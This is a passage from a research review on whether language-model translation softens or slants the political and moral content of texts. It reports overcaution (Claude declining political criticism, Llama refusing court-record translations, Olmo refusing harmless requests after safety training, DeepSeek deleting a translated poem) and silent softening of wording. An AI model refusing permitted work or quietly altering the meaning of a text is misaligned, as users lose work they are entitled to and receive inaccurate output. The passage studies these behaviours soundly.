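OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The February 2025 version has different rules for transforming a text and writing one. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that version, a model may transform "restricted" content, which includes dangerous information and sensitive personal data, if the user supplied it. The ban extends to transformations only for "prohibited" content, meaning sexual content involving minors. The technology site TechYes gives translating a sentence about drugs as an example of what the rules allow.

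By these rules, a model should translate nearly any political text, though models can be much more reluctant to write political material themselves. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (Oversight Board, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4 declined to produce material criticizing a government, partly because such material could put people at risk or inflame tensions. A model could apply that caution to writing a protest leaflet and still translate one that a user pastes in.

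The ban on transforming sexual content involving minors is easy to defend but hard to apply to court records. Many of the Swiss rulings describe child abuse because judges have to decide whether it happened. Read literally, the ban could stop a model from translating evidence against an abuser. Developers would have to decide whether official records count as sexual content and how a model can recognize such records.

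The service around a model may apply its own filters in addition to the model's rules. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists the codes that Gemini returns when it stops writing. Customers can adjust the filter for harmful content but not the one for sensitive personal information, and another filter looks for text that may be copied from elsewhere. A filter could therefore block a news agency's article even if all the agency's instructions to the model were right. Gemini's codes give a reason for stopping, whereas PaLM's record in 2023 contained only the word "blocked".

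### How far instructions help

Users can prevent most unwanted commentary with a one-sentence instruction. Briakou and colleagues found that telling models to output "the translation and nothing else" worked quite well, and the GDELT Project used nearly the same wording in its tests of Gemini. This kind of instruction is less effective at preventing refusals.

Wuhrmann and colleagues tried to reduce refusals and disclaimers with system prompts, which are instructions a model receives before the user's request. They tested Llama 3.3 on 500 requests, half of which had previously drawn a refusal or a disclaimer. A one-sentence prompt saying that the model was an assistant at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court halved the refusals and reduced the disclaimers. A much longer prompt that explicitly permitted disturbing content and prohibited softening and warnings mainly reduced the disclaimers and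 had only a moderate effect on refusals.

The explicit permission may have worked less well against refusals because mentioning explicit and violent material makes the model more likely to refuse, as the instruction to preserve profanity may have done with Llama 3.1 8B. The short prompt gave a legitimate reason for the task without mentioning anything alarming. However, the researchers ran each prompt only once per request, and they want a larger test before anyone relies on the differences.

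Telling a model to leave out comments can also hide a problem, because a disclaimer at least alerts the reader that the model has reacted to the text. If the model stops adding disclaimers but keeps choosing milder words, the translation will look cleaner without being more accurate. Anyone who tests such a prompt should therefore compare the translation's wording with the source as well as count the disclaimers.

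Briakou and colleagues mention a better option, having the model put its comments in a separate field from the translation. The user then gets the complete text and can read, ignore or switch off the comments. Someone translating a letter in a chat window can ask for this, but people reading automatically translated posts on a social network cannot, because the company that runs the network writes the prompt.

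## Is English the cause?

No study has yet shown that models change the politics or morals of a text because they learned mostly from English. English clearly influences the internal workings of many models, but researchers have mostly demonstrated this with neutral words such as "flower". The best evidence on the source of models' political leanings concerns the opinions they give, not their translations.

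### Four possible causes

Suppose a model softens attacks on a government when it translates from German into Polish. Neither text is in English, but English could still be the cause in two ways. The model may have picked up attitudes and habits of phrasing from the English text that dominates its training. Or it may represent the German internally in a form close to English, and so lose distinctions that English doesn't make.

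The cause could also have little to do with English. The developer may have rewarded mild wording in post-training, or the milder verb may be the usual one in Polish, in which case a human translator might have chosen it too.

| Cause | What the German–Polish translations should show | Present before post-training? | If the share of English falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-heavy training text | A lean towards views and phrasing common in English, in both directions | Yes | The lean shrinks |
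| English-like internal processing | The same losses as in a translation made by way of English | Yes | The losses shrink |
| Post-training | A lean that varies with the developer | No | Little change |
| Target-language norms | Polish usage in one direction, German usage in the other | Yes | Little change |

Several causes can operate at once. Most of the comparisons Meta used to post-train Llama 3 were in English, so a lean that first appears in post-training could still come from English-speaking annotators. Translations into English are also a poor test, because English training and English norms would both shift them in the same direction.

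### From *fleur* to "flower" to 花

The idea that models work in English internally rests largely on a technique called the logit lens. An LLM processes text in layers, each of which adjusts lists of numbers passed on by the previous layer. The model normally turns these numbers into probabilities for the next word only after the last layer. With the logit lens, researchers do this after each layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

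*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens, which shows the words a model would predict at each layer, to Llama 2, whose training data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One task gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations and asked it to translate a fifth, such as *fleur* ("flower"). In the largest version, which has 80 layers, no language stood out in the first 40. The English word was the most likely from about layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word, 花, became the most likely only in the last ten.

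Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 works with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They don't conclude that the model translates into English and then out of it. The numbers in its middle layers contain much information that the logit lens can't show.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, extended the method to whole sentences and four other models. They counted how often the English equivalent of a word appeared in the middle layers before the model wrote the word. For Mandarin, the share was 71% in Gemma 2, which its developers had trained on one language, 69% in Mixtral (five languages), 55% in Llama 3.1 (eight) and 41% in Aya 23 (23), so the models trained on more languages relied less on English. The English equivalents appeared mostly for nouns and verbs, which also carry much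 of a text's judgment. In Llama and Aya, they seldom appeared for words such as articles and prepositions.

Schut and colleagues also changed the models' internal numbers to push their text towards a chosen topic. They subtracted a model's numbers for other sentences from its numbers for sentences about that topic, and added the result while the model was writing. This generally worked better when the sentences were in English than when they were in the language the model was writing. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens alone, because it shows that the English-like numbers affect what the model writes.

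### A detour that isn't quite English

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) examines translation itself. When Llama 3 translates the German sentence *Ich sah den roten Apfel* ("I saw the red apple") into French, its middle layers favour the English word "apple" over "red". French puts the noun first, as in *pomme rouge*, so the model is already using French word order while the closest word is still English. Someone translating by way of English would first have written "red apple".

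Aya Expanse also showed English words in its middle layers, but mGPT, which its developers trained on a balanced mix of languages, did not. This fits the idea that English-heavy training causes the detour. But mGPT has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the other two have 8 billion, so size may also contribute to the difference.

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training their own small models on five languages. They varied the share of English from 90% to 20%, and also trained a model without any English. In all the 12-layer models, the middle layers used many of the same internal features for every language. A space shared between languages therefore doesn't depend on English, though it may still be closer to English when English dominates the training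 data.

How English the middle layers look also depends on the method used to examine them. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied several methods to the same internal states. The logit lens showed the most English. The tuned lens, which adds a correction learned from the model's final layer, showed less. So did a method that compares each state with the model's typical states for each language, especially in models such as Llama 3.1.

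The lower estimates could still be wrong, because the tuned lens learns to predict the model's final, non-English output and could therefore hide a detour through English. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for that reason. Nobody knows the model's true internal language, if it has one, so the methods can't be checked against a correct answer. They do agree in finding relatively little English in the most multilingual models. Bayazit and colleagues expected post-training to make the internal states more English, but it made little difference.

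### Would such a detour change a text's values?

None of these studies tested whether English-like processing changes the judgments in a translated text. Wendler and colleagues say it might affect emotional stance, but leave this to future work. Passing through an English word like "flower" or "apple" does no harm. English also doesn't force a model to soften anything, since it has words for lying and for beating someone with a club.

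The risk is greatest where English lacks a distinction that the source and target languages both make. A German protester who addresses a minister as *du* instead of the formal *Sie* is being disrespectful, and French can show this with *tu* instead of *vous*. English uses "you" for both. If a model often translated this *du* as *vous*, and human translators rarely did, English would be a likely cause, particularly if models trained on less English made the mistake less often. But the loss isn't inevitable, because the model's internal numbers may still encode the disrespect even when the nearest English word is "you".

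English seems to affect how models write in other languages. *I play of the cello* reviews earlier work in which models overused English-like vocabulary and syntax in those languages. This need not change a text's political or moral content, since a Polish translation with English-like syntax may be clumsy but can still be as hostile as the original.

### What models absorb and what developers add

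A lean could come from what Sharkey calls the "mass ideology" of the training data, which nobody plans, or the "elite ideology" of the developers, which often reflects pressure from governments, investors and the media. Sharkey saw the two conflict when DeepSeek translated a poem about Taiwanese democracy and then deleted the result.

Sharkey blames human translators for DeepL's habits and the Chinese state for DeepSeek's restrictions, and neither source has to be English. He tested translations but didn't compare one model before and after post-training, so he had to infer which source was responsible.

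Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for mass ideology in the data itself. They used LLMs to classify samples of the documents that went into several open models as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. For OLMo 3, whose developers publish data from each stage of training, they found:

| Stage of training | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
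|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| Final part of pretraining | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.7 |
| Post-training: example answers | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 |
| Post-training: preferred and rejected answers | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 |

The post-training data contains less political content, but that content leans further left. Ceron and colleagues also compared the stances in the data with the models' stances on eight issues, such as migration and social welfare. The average correlation was 0.88. For OLMo 3, it was already about 0.92 before post-training, which suggests that the model's leanings formed early.

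The correlation between a model's stances and those in its pretraining data is weaker evidence than it looks. The stances in different pretraining collections correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model's stances would probably match those in a collection it wasn't trained on almost as well as those in its own. Changing the data and retraining the model would be a better test.

The study also can't show that English websites lean further left than, say, German or Polish ones, because Ceron and colleagues removed the documents in other languages. They didn't test translation either.

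### The case for post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached a different conclusion about countries. They tested seven models before and after post-training, using short accounts of disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down. The models had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent also swapped the countries' roles, so that a model that tended to side against intruders would not seem to favour a country.

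Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China before post-training and favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. In six of the seven before-and-after pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction one might expect from the developer's country. Western models became less favourable to China, and all the Chinese models except Yi became more favourable. With only seven pairs, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. The size of the shifts gives somewhat stronger support (p = 0.03).

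Bladon and Bent go too far when they use the Qwen result to argue that training text doesn't matter. They say a neutral model would be surprising because the pretraining data was mainly Chinese. But Takase and Honda estimated that the data for the later Qwen 3 was 73.4% English. If Qwen 2.5 had a similar mix, there is less reason to expect a preference for China before post-training. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that the earlier versions may have had preferences that a multiple-choice question didn't bring out.

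The two studies' findings may both be right, because they concern different subjects and mostly different models. A company has more reason to adjust what its model says about its own country than about childcare. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, suggest another possible explanation. They asked models to make thousands of arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, and checked whether each favourite answer survived when they put the question in a different setting. In OLMo 3, most of the lasting preferences were present before post-training. Post-training mainly added preferences that depended on the setting:

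| Stage of OLMo 3's training | Lasting preferences | Preferences that depended on the setting |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 9.8% of questions | 8.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Ceron and colleagues averaged the models' answers over 72 versions of every statement, so they would mostly have picked up lasting preferences. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Qwen's preference for China emerged only after pretraining, yet it survived rewording and even appeared with invented countries that had Chinese-sounding names.

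Post-training is also a plausible source of softening. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traces a preference for harmless options in OLMo 3.1 through each stage of training. The preference stayed flat until the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected chat responses, then rose sharply. A related model, whose pairs compared reasoning quality instead, showed no such rise. A model that has learned to prefer harmless options might also prefer "misled" to "lied", but the paper didn't test translation. Researchers could test this by having OLMo translate the same insults after each stage.

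### Models change sides with the language

If models carried English-speaking attitudes into every language, their politics should stay much the same whichever language they write in. They don't. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, asked four models to write letters, reports and stories about 60 political issues. Each model got 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. On issues concerning China, all four were much more likely to write something entirely positive in Chinese:

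| Model | Developer's country | Entirely positive, in English | Entirely positive, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | US | 6.0% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | US | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3 | China | 6.3% | 29.5% |

Over all 60 issues, the language of the prompt made slightly more difference than the developer's country. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions of stances, the average gap was 0.066 for language and 0.056 for country. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) also found that both factors mattered when 19 models described 3,991 political figures in six languages. The answers in English, French and Spanish were strongly correlated. English may have influenced the other two, or the texts the models learned from may express similar views in all three languages.

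Bladon and Bent found that Mistral, a French model, favoured France only when they prompted it in French. But they used Claude to translate the scenarios, so a change of tone in translation could partly explain the result.

These results concern text that models write themselves rather than translate. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) offers the explanation that models draw on different cultural information depending on the language of the question. Similarly, a model translating a text may use the political vocabulary that is usual in the target language.

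ChatGPT-4 leaned left when translating into English and right when translating into Hebrew, which fits this explanation better than a uniform pull towards English. But the result comes from a single older model, so it is weak evidence about LLMs generally.

A system can also exaggerate the norms it learns. Suppose human translators, in similar contexts, translate a certain word as "militant" 55% of the time and "terrorist" 45% of the time. A system that always picks the most probable word would write "militant" every time. Its translations would favor "militant" much more strongly than the human ones, even though it had learned the human proportions perfectly. This would happen even if its training data contained no English beyond those translations. Always picking the most probable word could also explain some of the flattening of rude and polite comments, since very rude wording is seldom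 the most common choice.

The evidence on party speeches doesn't identify English as the cause either. The ranking of parties by translation quality was similar for Llama and Qwen, and the gaps between parties appeared in other target languages as well as English. But both models are English-centric, so a shared English influence could still explain the similar rankings. A model trained mostly on another language would make a better comparison.

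### Through English and back

*Метрики культурно-семантической эквивалентности для больших языковых моделей* ("Metrics of cultural-semantic equivalence for large language models", 2026) tests the effect of English more directly. An LLM translated 483 Russian texts and 483 texts in Lingala, a language of Central Africa, into English and back. The study used embeddings to compare each result with its original.

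The Russian texts stayed close to their originals, although the pattern of similarities among them was only moderately well preserved. The Lingala texts changed much more on both measures. Unlike the Russian texts, they also drifted slightly but consistently toward one end of a scale between two opposed meanings.

We would expect a consistent drift if English imposed its own way of organizing meaning, but the study didn't compare English with another intermediate language. LLMs have seen far less Lingala than Russian, so the Lingala texts might have changed just as much if they had been translated through French, an official language in the countries where most Lingala speakers live. The embeddings may also represent Lingala less well.

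The two sets of texts differed in other ways too. Native speakers had written the Russian texts as complete descriptions and stories. Each Lingala text was six lines joined together from a collection that had already lost its capitals, digits and punctuation. A model may have changed these fragments to make them coherent, which would have nothing to do with English. The texts also weren't chosen for their political content, so the study can't show whether English softens an accusation.

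### The missing experiment

Sharkey tested political translations but didn't vary the amount of English in a model's training. The Russian–Lingala study tested translation through English, but not of political texts. The studies of internal representations that involved translation used single words or mostly simple sentences. The other studies measured opinions, preferences or writing.

Researchers could settle the question by training several models that differ only in their share of English. Harrasse and colleagues trained the closest existing models, but as they cut English from 90% to 20%, the share of each other language rose from 2.5% to 20%. If the model with 20% English translated German more faithfully, the reason could be less English or eight times as much German.

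To avoid this, every model should be trained on the same German and Polish texts. One model's data might be 80% English, 5% German, 5% Polish and 10% other languages. Another's might be only 20% English, with more of those other languages. A third model's data should be 80% French, to show whether any dominant language would have the same effect as English.

All the models would then translate the same political texts between German and Polish, in both directions. Professional translations would show how much softening is normal. The table gives three invented sets of results, as the percentage of hostile texts that each model softens beyond the human rate.

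| Mostly English | 20% English | Mostly French | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2% | 2% | English |
| 6% | 2% | 6% | Any dominant language |
| 4% | 4% | 4% | Something the models share, such as their method of choosing words |

If the first pattern appeared, researchers would still need to separate the effect of English from that of the opinions people express in it. They could train another model on French translations of the English texts. If it softened hostile texts as much as the English-heavy model did, the opinions or style of the texts would be a more likely cause than the language. The translations would have to be good, since they could introduce shifts of their own.

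A test for English-like internal processing would have each model translate every text three ways: directly, through English, and through another language it knows equally well. If the direct translations shared more shifts with those made through English than with those made through the other language, the model's internal processing would be a likely cause. Insults that depend on the informal German *du*, or on a similar distinction in Polish, would be especially useful test cases.

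The models should do all of this before and after identical post-training, which is possible because a model can translate from a minimal prompt even without post-training. Repeating the post-training with comparisons made by German or Polish annotators would show whether the annotators' language and culture matter.

Researchers would also have to train each kind of model several times. Testing a thousand texts measures one model precisely, but two models can differ by chance even if they were trained on the same data. Repeated training would make the full experiment expensive. Small models would cost less, but models the size of those Harrasse and colleagues trained, with up to about 180 million parameters, are unlikely to translate a political speech well. Continuing to train one existing model on different mixes of languages would also cost less, although its original training would still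 influence the results. Researchers could start by comparing direct translations with translations made through English and through another language, which requires no training.

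## What does this mean for aligning models across languages?

Researchers translate questionnaires and moral dilemmas to compare a model's values in different languages, and developers translate examples to teach a model values. If a translation changes the political or moral content, it can distort the test result or change what the model learns. The evidence on testing is fairly good, and suggests that translation explains some of the differences between languages but few of the large ones. The evidence on training is weaker, because studies that compare translated examples with ones originally written in the language have usually changed the subject of the examples too.

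### One questionnaire, several translations

If a model answers a political questionnaire differently in Spanish and English, it may be responding to the language, or the Spanish questions may differ slightly in meaning. Comparing one Spanish version with one English version can't show which. Researchers can instead test several Spanish translations. If the gap from English stays about the same, the wording of one particular translation is not the cause.

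Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements. It scores respondents from −10 to 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social one (libertarian to authoritarian). They gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions four times each. They then repeated the test with DeepL's Spanish and French translations of the English statements. Finally, they reworded all three official versions by having DeepL translate them into German and back.

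The table shows some of the gaps on the economic axis. A positive number means the model scored further right in the first language.

| Model and languages | Official versions | DeepL versions | Reworded versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, French minus English | +4.8 | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| GPT-3.5, Spanish minus English | +2.1 | +2.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2, French minus English | −1.7 | −1.6 | −3.1 |
| Mistral Large, Spanish minus English | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.6 |
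| Qwen 2.5, Spanish minus French | −0.3 | +1.1 | −1.0 |

With the official versions, 13 of the 30 gaps were robust, meaning they didn't depend on a handful of statements. Twelve of the 13 remained robust with DeepL's translations. Answers to individual statements also matched closely, with correlations of 0.946 between the two Spanish versions and 0.944 between the two French ones, although DeepL worded 55 of the 62 Spanish statements differently.

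The overall score can change even when correlations are this high. A correlation stays the same if every answer shifts by the same amount, but the score adds those shifts up. A few statements can also account for much of a difference. On the economic axis, five of the 18 statements accounted for 57% of the differences between the official Spanish and English versions. Qwen's gap between Spanish and French could therefore change sign even though most of its answers stayed the same.

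The design doesn't entirely rule out translation effects. Both Spanish versions come from the same English statements, so if Spanish has no exact equivalent for an English political term, both may shift the meaning in the same way. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore do not claim to have isolated the effect of language alone.

When the researchers reworded the English statements by translating them into German and back, four of the five models moved right on the economic axis by 0.9 to 2.5 points, as much as most changes of language moved them. The translation may have made some statements milder and easier to agree with, or the models may have answered differently because the researchers ran the two versions at different times. A gap of a point or two between languages therefore means little until researchers know how far rewording alone would move the score.

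All five models stayed on the economic left in all three languages, but their order changed. Four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped places between English and each of the other languages. Some of these swaps involved near ties, such as GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which were 0.06 points apart on the English social axis. So a finding that models lean left is more likely to hold in another language than a finding that one model is further left than another.

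### More languages, one translation each

Most multilingual studies of this kind have only one translation per language. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the official Political Compass test to seven open models in 14 languages. They varied the instruction around each statement in 11 ways but left the statements unchanged. English answers were usually among the most left-wing and libertarian. Answers in Slovenian, Turkish, Polish and Persian were often closer to the centre, or even on the authoritarian right.

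Fourteen languages make 91 pairs. On the social axis, the number of pairs with a significant difference ranged from 16 for Qwen 3 8B to 53 for Aya Expanse 32B. These counts are a poor measure of how large the differences are. Aya Expanse 32B has the highest count even though nearly all its languages are close together. Its answers changed little when the instruction changed, so a statistical test can detect even small differences.

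According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* compared models' responses to 239 statements from voting advice websites in five Western European languages and found very few significant differences. The study used closely related languages and kept only the six of 15 models that gave stable answers. Both choices would reduce the differences.

### When a test has right answers

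Translation errors affect tests of knowledge and reasoning too, but more uniformly. Thellmann and colleagues examined well-known English tests that DeepL had translated into 20 other EU languages. In one question, the answer "Wrong" became *Faux* ("false") in French, which turned a moral judgment into a factual one. A model answered the question correctly in English but not in French.

Across eight models, accuracy was 6 to 8 percentage points lower on translations with at least one marked error. This estimate adjusts for whether the model could answer the English original and for faults in that original. GPT-5.2 marked errors in the translations used for 63% of the answers, which implies errors lowered overall scores by about four points. Its markings matched those of human experts only moderately, so the true share could be quite different.

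The errors barely changed the ranking of the models. That makes sense for tests with right answers, since an error makes the right answer harder for every model to find. But a political statement has no right answer, and mistranslating it may push one model towards agreeing and another towards disagreeing. Stable rankings on school subjects therefore don't guarantee that surveys of values are equally safe to translate.

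### Moral stories in French

Moral dilemmas are particularly sensitive to softening. *HistoiresMorales* (Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to translate 12,000 short English stories into French. Each story has a norm, a situation, and a moral and an immoral way to act. In one, an employee helps John, who then tells him to get lost. With a simple translation prompt, GPT-3.5 translated "get lost" as *partir* ("leave"), which makes John sound much less rude. It used the ruder *dégager* only once the prompt included examples of earlier errors, with explanations.

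If the whole collection had kept the softer wording, the immoral actions would have been harder to recognize in French. A model might then have made more mistakes, and researchers might have concluded that its morals were worse in French.

With the improved translations, Mistral 7B chose the moral action in 93.8% of the English stories but only 83.6% of the French ones. Poor translation is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Llama 3.1 8B, given the same stories, chose the moral action in 97.2% of those it judged in French and 97.9% in English. The researchers suspect that Mistral had seen too little French in training. Llama refused to judge about 116 stories per run in French and 29 in English, so a model's refusals can differ between languages even when its judgments are nearly identical.

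### Judgments collected in each language

Researchers can avoid translation by collecting dilemmas, and people's judgments of them, separately in each language. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used one such collection, UniMoral, as well as several translated ones. It tested 13 open models in six languages and scored how well the models' judgments matched people's, with 1 as a perfect match.

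| Language | Match with native judgments in UniMoral |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Nobody had translated these dilemmas, so translation can't explain the differences. But the low score for Hindi doesn't prove that models impose English-speaking values on Hindi speakers. The models may understand Hindi less well. The people who judged the Hindi dilemmas may also have disagreed more with each other, which would make the majority's verdict harder to predict.

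The models didn't do best in the annotators' own language, either. On dilemmas that Chinese annotators judged, they scored highest with the Russian translations (0.51), followed closely by English, Chinese and Spanish.

The models' explanations varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues used Llama 3.3 to classify the moral reasoning of one model, Qwen 3.5 27B. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges an action by its consequences, was the most common type in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties was most common. An expert checked 40 of these classifications, all in English or Hindi, so the result for the other four languages depends on Llama's classifications alone.

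Asking a model questions in the local language doesn't necessarily bring its answers closer to local values. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models and found that their answers fit local values slightly worse in Arabic, Persian or Turkish than in English, by an average of 0.050 points on the study's scale. The study can't establish whether the cause is weaker cultural understanding or a weaker grasp of the languages.

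### One Ukrainian statement, two analyses

In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) found a sharper political contrast with a single document. In May 2019, Ukrainian civil society groups published a joint statement of "red lines" that the new president, Volodymyr Zelensky, should not cross, such as reversing the country's language laws. Smirnov gave ChatGPT 5.2 the English version and wrote to it in Russian in one conversation and in Ukrainian in another. In each conversation, Smirnov asked the model to translate the statement, analyse its political meaning and describe its signatories.

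The two analyses agreed on the facts, such as Zelensky's 73% of the vote and the absence of trade unions among the signatories. Their judgments differed:

| | In Russian | In Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| The signatories | a "quasi-elite" | a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" |
| What they were doing | "ideological supervision" | "normative restraint from below" |
| The statement | a "manifesto of limited sovereignty" | a "political declaration of conditions of loyalty" |

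Smirnov favors the explanation that much Russian-language text about these groups comes from state media and their allies, while much of the Ukrainian text comes from pro-reform media or the groups themselves. If so, the model would have learned a different vocabulary in each language.

ChatGPT's first task in the study was translation, but the findings concern the analyses that followed and don't show that it slanted either translation. The translations may still have influenced the analyses, since each was already in the conversation when the model wrote its analysis. If the Russian version had turned the groups' concerns into threats, that could partly explain the harsh verdict. Giving the model professional translations in both languages would remove this possibility.

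Chance is another possible explanation. Smirnov held only one conversation per language, and a model can give noticeably different answers to the same request. Each analysis matches the political vocabulary of its language, which makes chance alone less likely, but repeated conversations would be needed to show how consistent the pattern is.

### Teaching values through translated examples

Developers have far more English examples of good and bad answers than examples in other languages, so translating the English ones is an obvious shortcut. This works if people who prefer one answer in English would also prefer its translation. *MuRating* (2025), which describes a way to select high-quality training text in many languages, makes this assumption about pairs of texts. It also warns that scores for single texts are more vulnerable to small changes of tone in translation.

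A translation system that makes everything a little milder would usually preserve annotators' preferences between answers, because the harsher answer would still be harsher. Problems arise when one answer is better because of its tone. Suppose annotators prefer an answer that calls reading a partner's messages "a betrayal" to one that calls it "a mistake". If the translation uses a word for "mistake" in both, the model can no longer learn from the pair how serious the act is.

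Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, compared several sets of preferences directly. Native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese rated models' answers to questions about their own and other cultures, and the researchers used the best and worst answers to train four small models. They trained the same models on two translated English collections, UltraFeedback and OpenOrca, and on HelpSteer3, in which people had rated answers in several languages without any translation from English. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers to new cultural questions from 1 to 10. Averaged over the four models, the scores for Chinese were:

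| Training examples | Origin | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | | | 5.27 |
| OpenOrca | Translated from English | General | 5.11 |
| UltraFeedback | Translated from English | General | 5.35 |
| HelpSteer3 | Native | General | 5.03 |
| CARE | Native | Culture | 5.75 |

CARE did best, but the scores don't show that native examples are better than translated ones, because HelpSteer3 is also native and had the lowest score. The subject of the examples therefore seems to matter more than their origin, which isn't surprising in a test about culture. The translated collections also contain AI-generated preferences, whereas people made those in the other two. A cleaner comparison would train two models on the same questions and answers, one with native speakers' ratings and the other with translated versions of ratings by English speakers.

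Values can also spread to other languages without translated examples. In their study of five Western European languages, Levy Yeyati and colleagues also trained models towards a political position using only English examples. They report that the models' answers moved almost equally in all five languages.

A small number of examples may be enough to change a model. Leteno and colleagues trained Mistral to prefer either the moral or the immoral actions in their stories. They saw an effect after 84 training pairs, and after 840 the model nearly always preferred the kind of action they had chosen. They deliberately made every pair favor that kind, and a softened translation would give a much weaker signal, so their results don't show how many softened examples it would take to change a model's values.

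Models that help select training data could also favour translated text. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) found that most of the models it tested preferred machine-translated Swedish sentences to more natural human alternatives. A developer who lets such a model choose between native and translated examples may end up with more translations, regardless of the values those translations contain.

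### Safety examples and local dangers

Safety training teaches a model which requests to refuse. Much of the multilingual material used in this training is translated too. All the multilingual requests in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, came from a collection of 2,800 requests that had been machine-translated into ten languages and then checked by professionals.

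Even a perfect translation may not convey why a request is dangerous. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) gives the example of a Bengali request for a US senator's Social Security number. An American reader will recognize an attempt to get private data that could be misused, but some countries have no equivalent number. The study found that translation quality had only a modest effect on how safely models responded.

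Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, produced harmful requests in 60 languages in two forms, one translated from English and the other referring to local groups, institutions or events. The English results poorly predicted the results in other languages. Olmo 3.1 32B gave unsafe answers to none of the original English requests but to 13.7% of the translations, while Llama 3.3 70B did so for 13.0% of the English requests and 5.3% of the translations.

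Most of the models gave fewer unsafe answers to the local versions than to the translations. When only the names differed, the models gave unsafe answers to both about equally often, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours involved were the same. A developer who tested only translations would therefore miss many of the failures.

Neuwinger and colleagues also trained smaller models on such requests and on harmless ones that looked similar. The table shows the shares of unsafe answers and needless refusals, averaged over the test languages.

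| Model | Unsafe answers before | After | Needless refusals before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 19.8% |

Apertus improved on both measures, whereas Olmo became safer but refused far more harmless requests. The training data combined translated and local examples, so the results don't show how much the local ones helped.

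Labels are a weak point in this kind of data. Each request is labeled harmful or harmless based on its English original or on how a program filled in the details. When speakers of 11 languages checked a sample, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. A model trained on wrong "harmless" labels may learn to answer requests that local people consider harmful. A test with the same errors could make a model look overcautious when its refusals were reasonable.

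*CultureGuard* (2025) addresses this problem with back-translation. It adapts English examples to another culture, has Google translate them, then translates each one back into English and keeps it only if its safety label is unchanged. This filter should catch many translations that turn a threat into something harmless. But the program that assigns the labels reads only English, so it may throw out or mislabel an insult that only native speakers would recognize.

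Adding local examples may not be enough if a model has learned about safety mostly in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared how models internally represent literal translations and local versions of harmful requests. Within a language, the two representations closely resembled each other, but both were only weakly connected to how the models represent harm in English. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that the language of a request matters more than whether it was translated or written for local readers.

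### Translations as political evidence

Officials, journalists and researchers who work from translations may also misjudge what people think. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o mistook more opponents of a proposal for supporters when it read translations of European Parliament speeches.

Suppose a public consultation drew 1,000 submissions, half of them against the proposal, and GPT-4o sorted them as accurately as it did those speeches. It would count about 445 as opposed if it worked from the originals, but only 360 to 390 if it worked from translations. An official who saw only the lower count would believe that a clear majority supported the proposal. The real error could be larger or smaller, because submissions from the public differ from parliamentary speeches.

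Translated archives pose a similar problem for researchers. If Gemini translated "armed personnel" as "militants" in the GDELT Project's television archive, as it did in an earlier test, a researcher searching for "militants" might conclude that Chinese broadcasters had taken a side. Keeping the original text alongside the translation would let the researcher check.

### The same values everywhere, or local ones?

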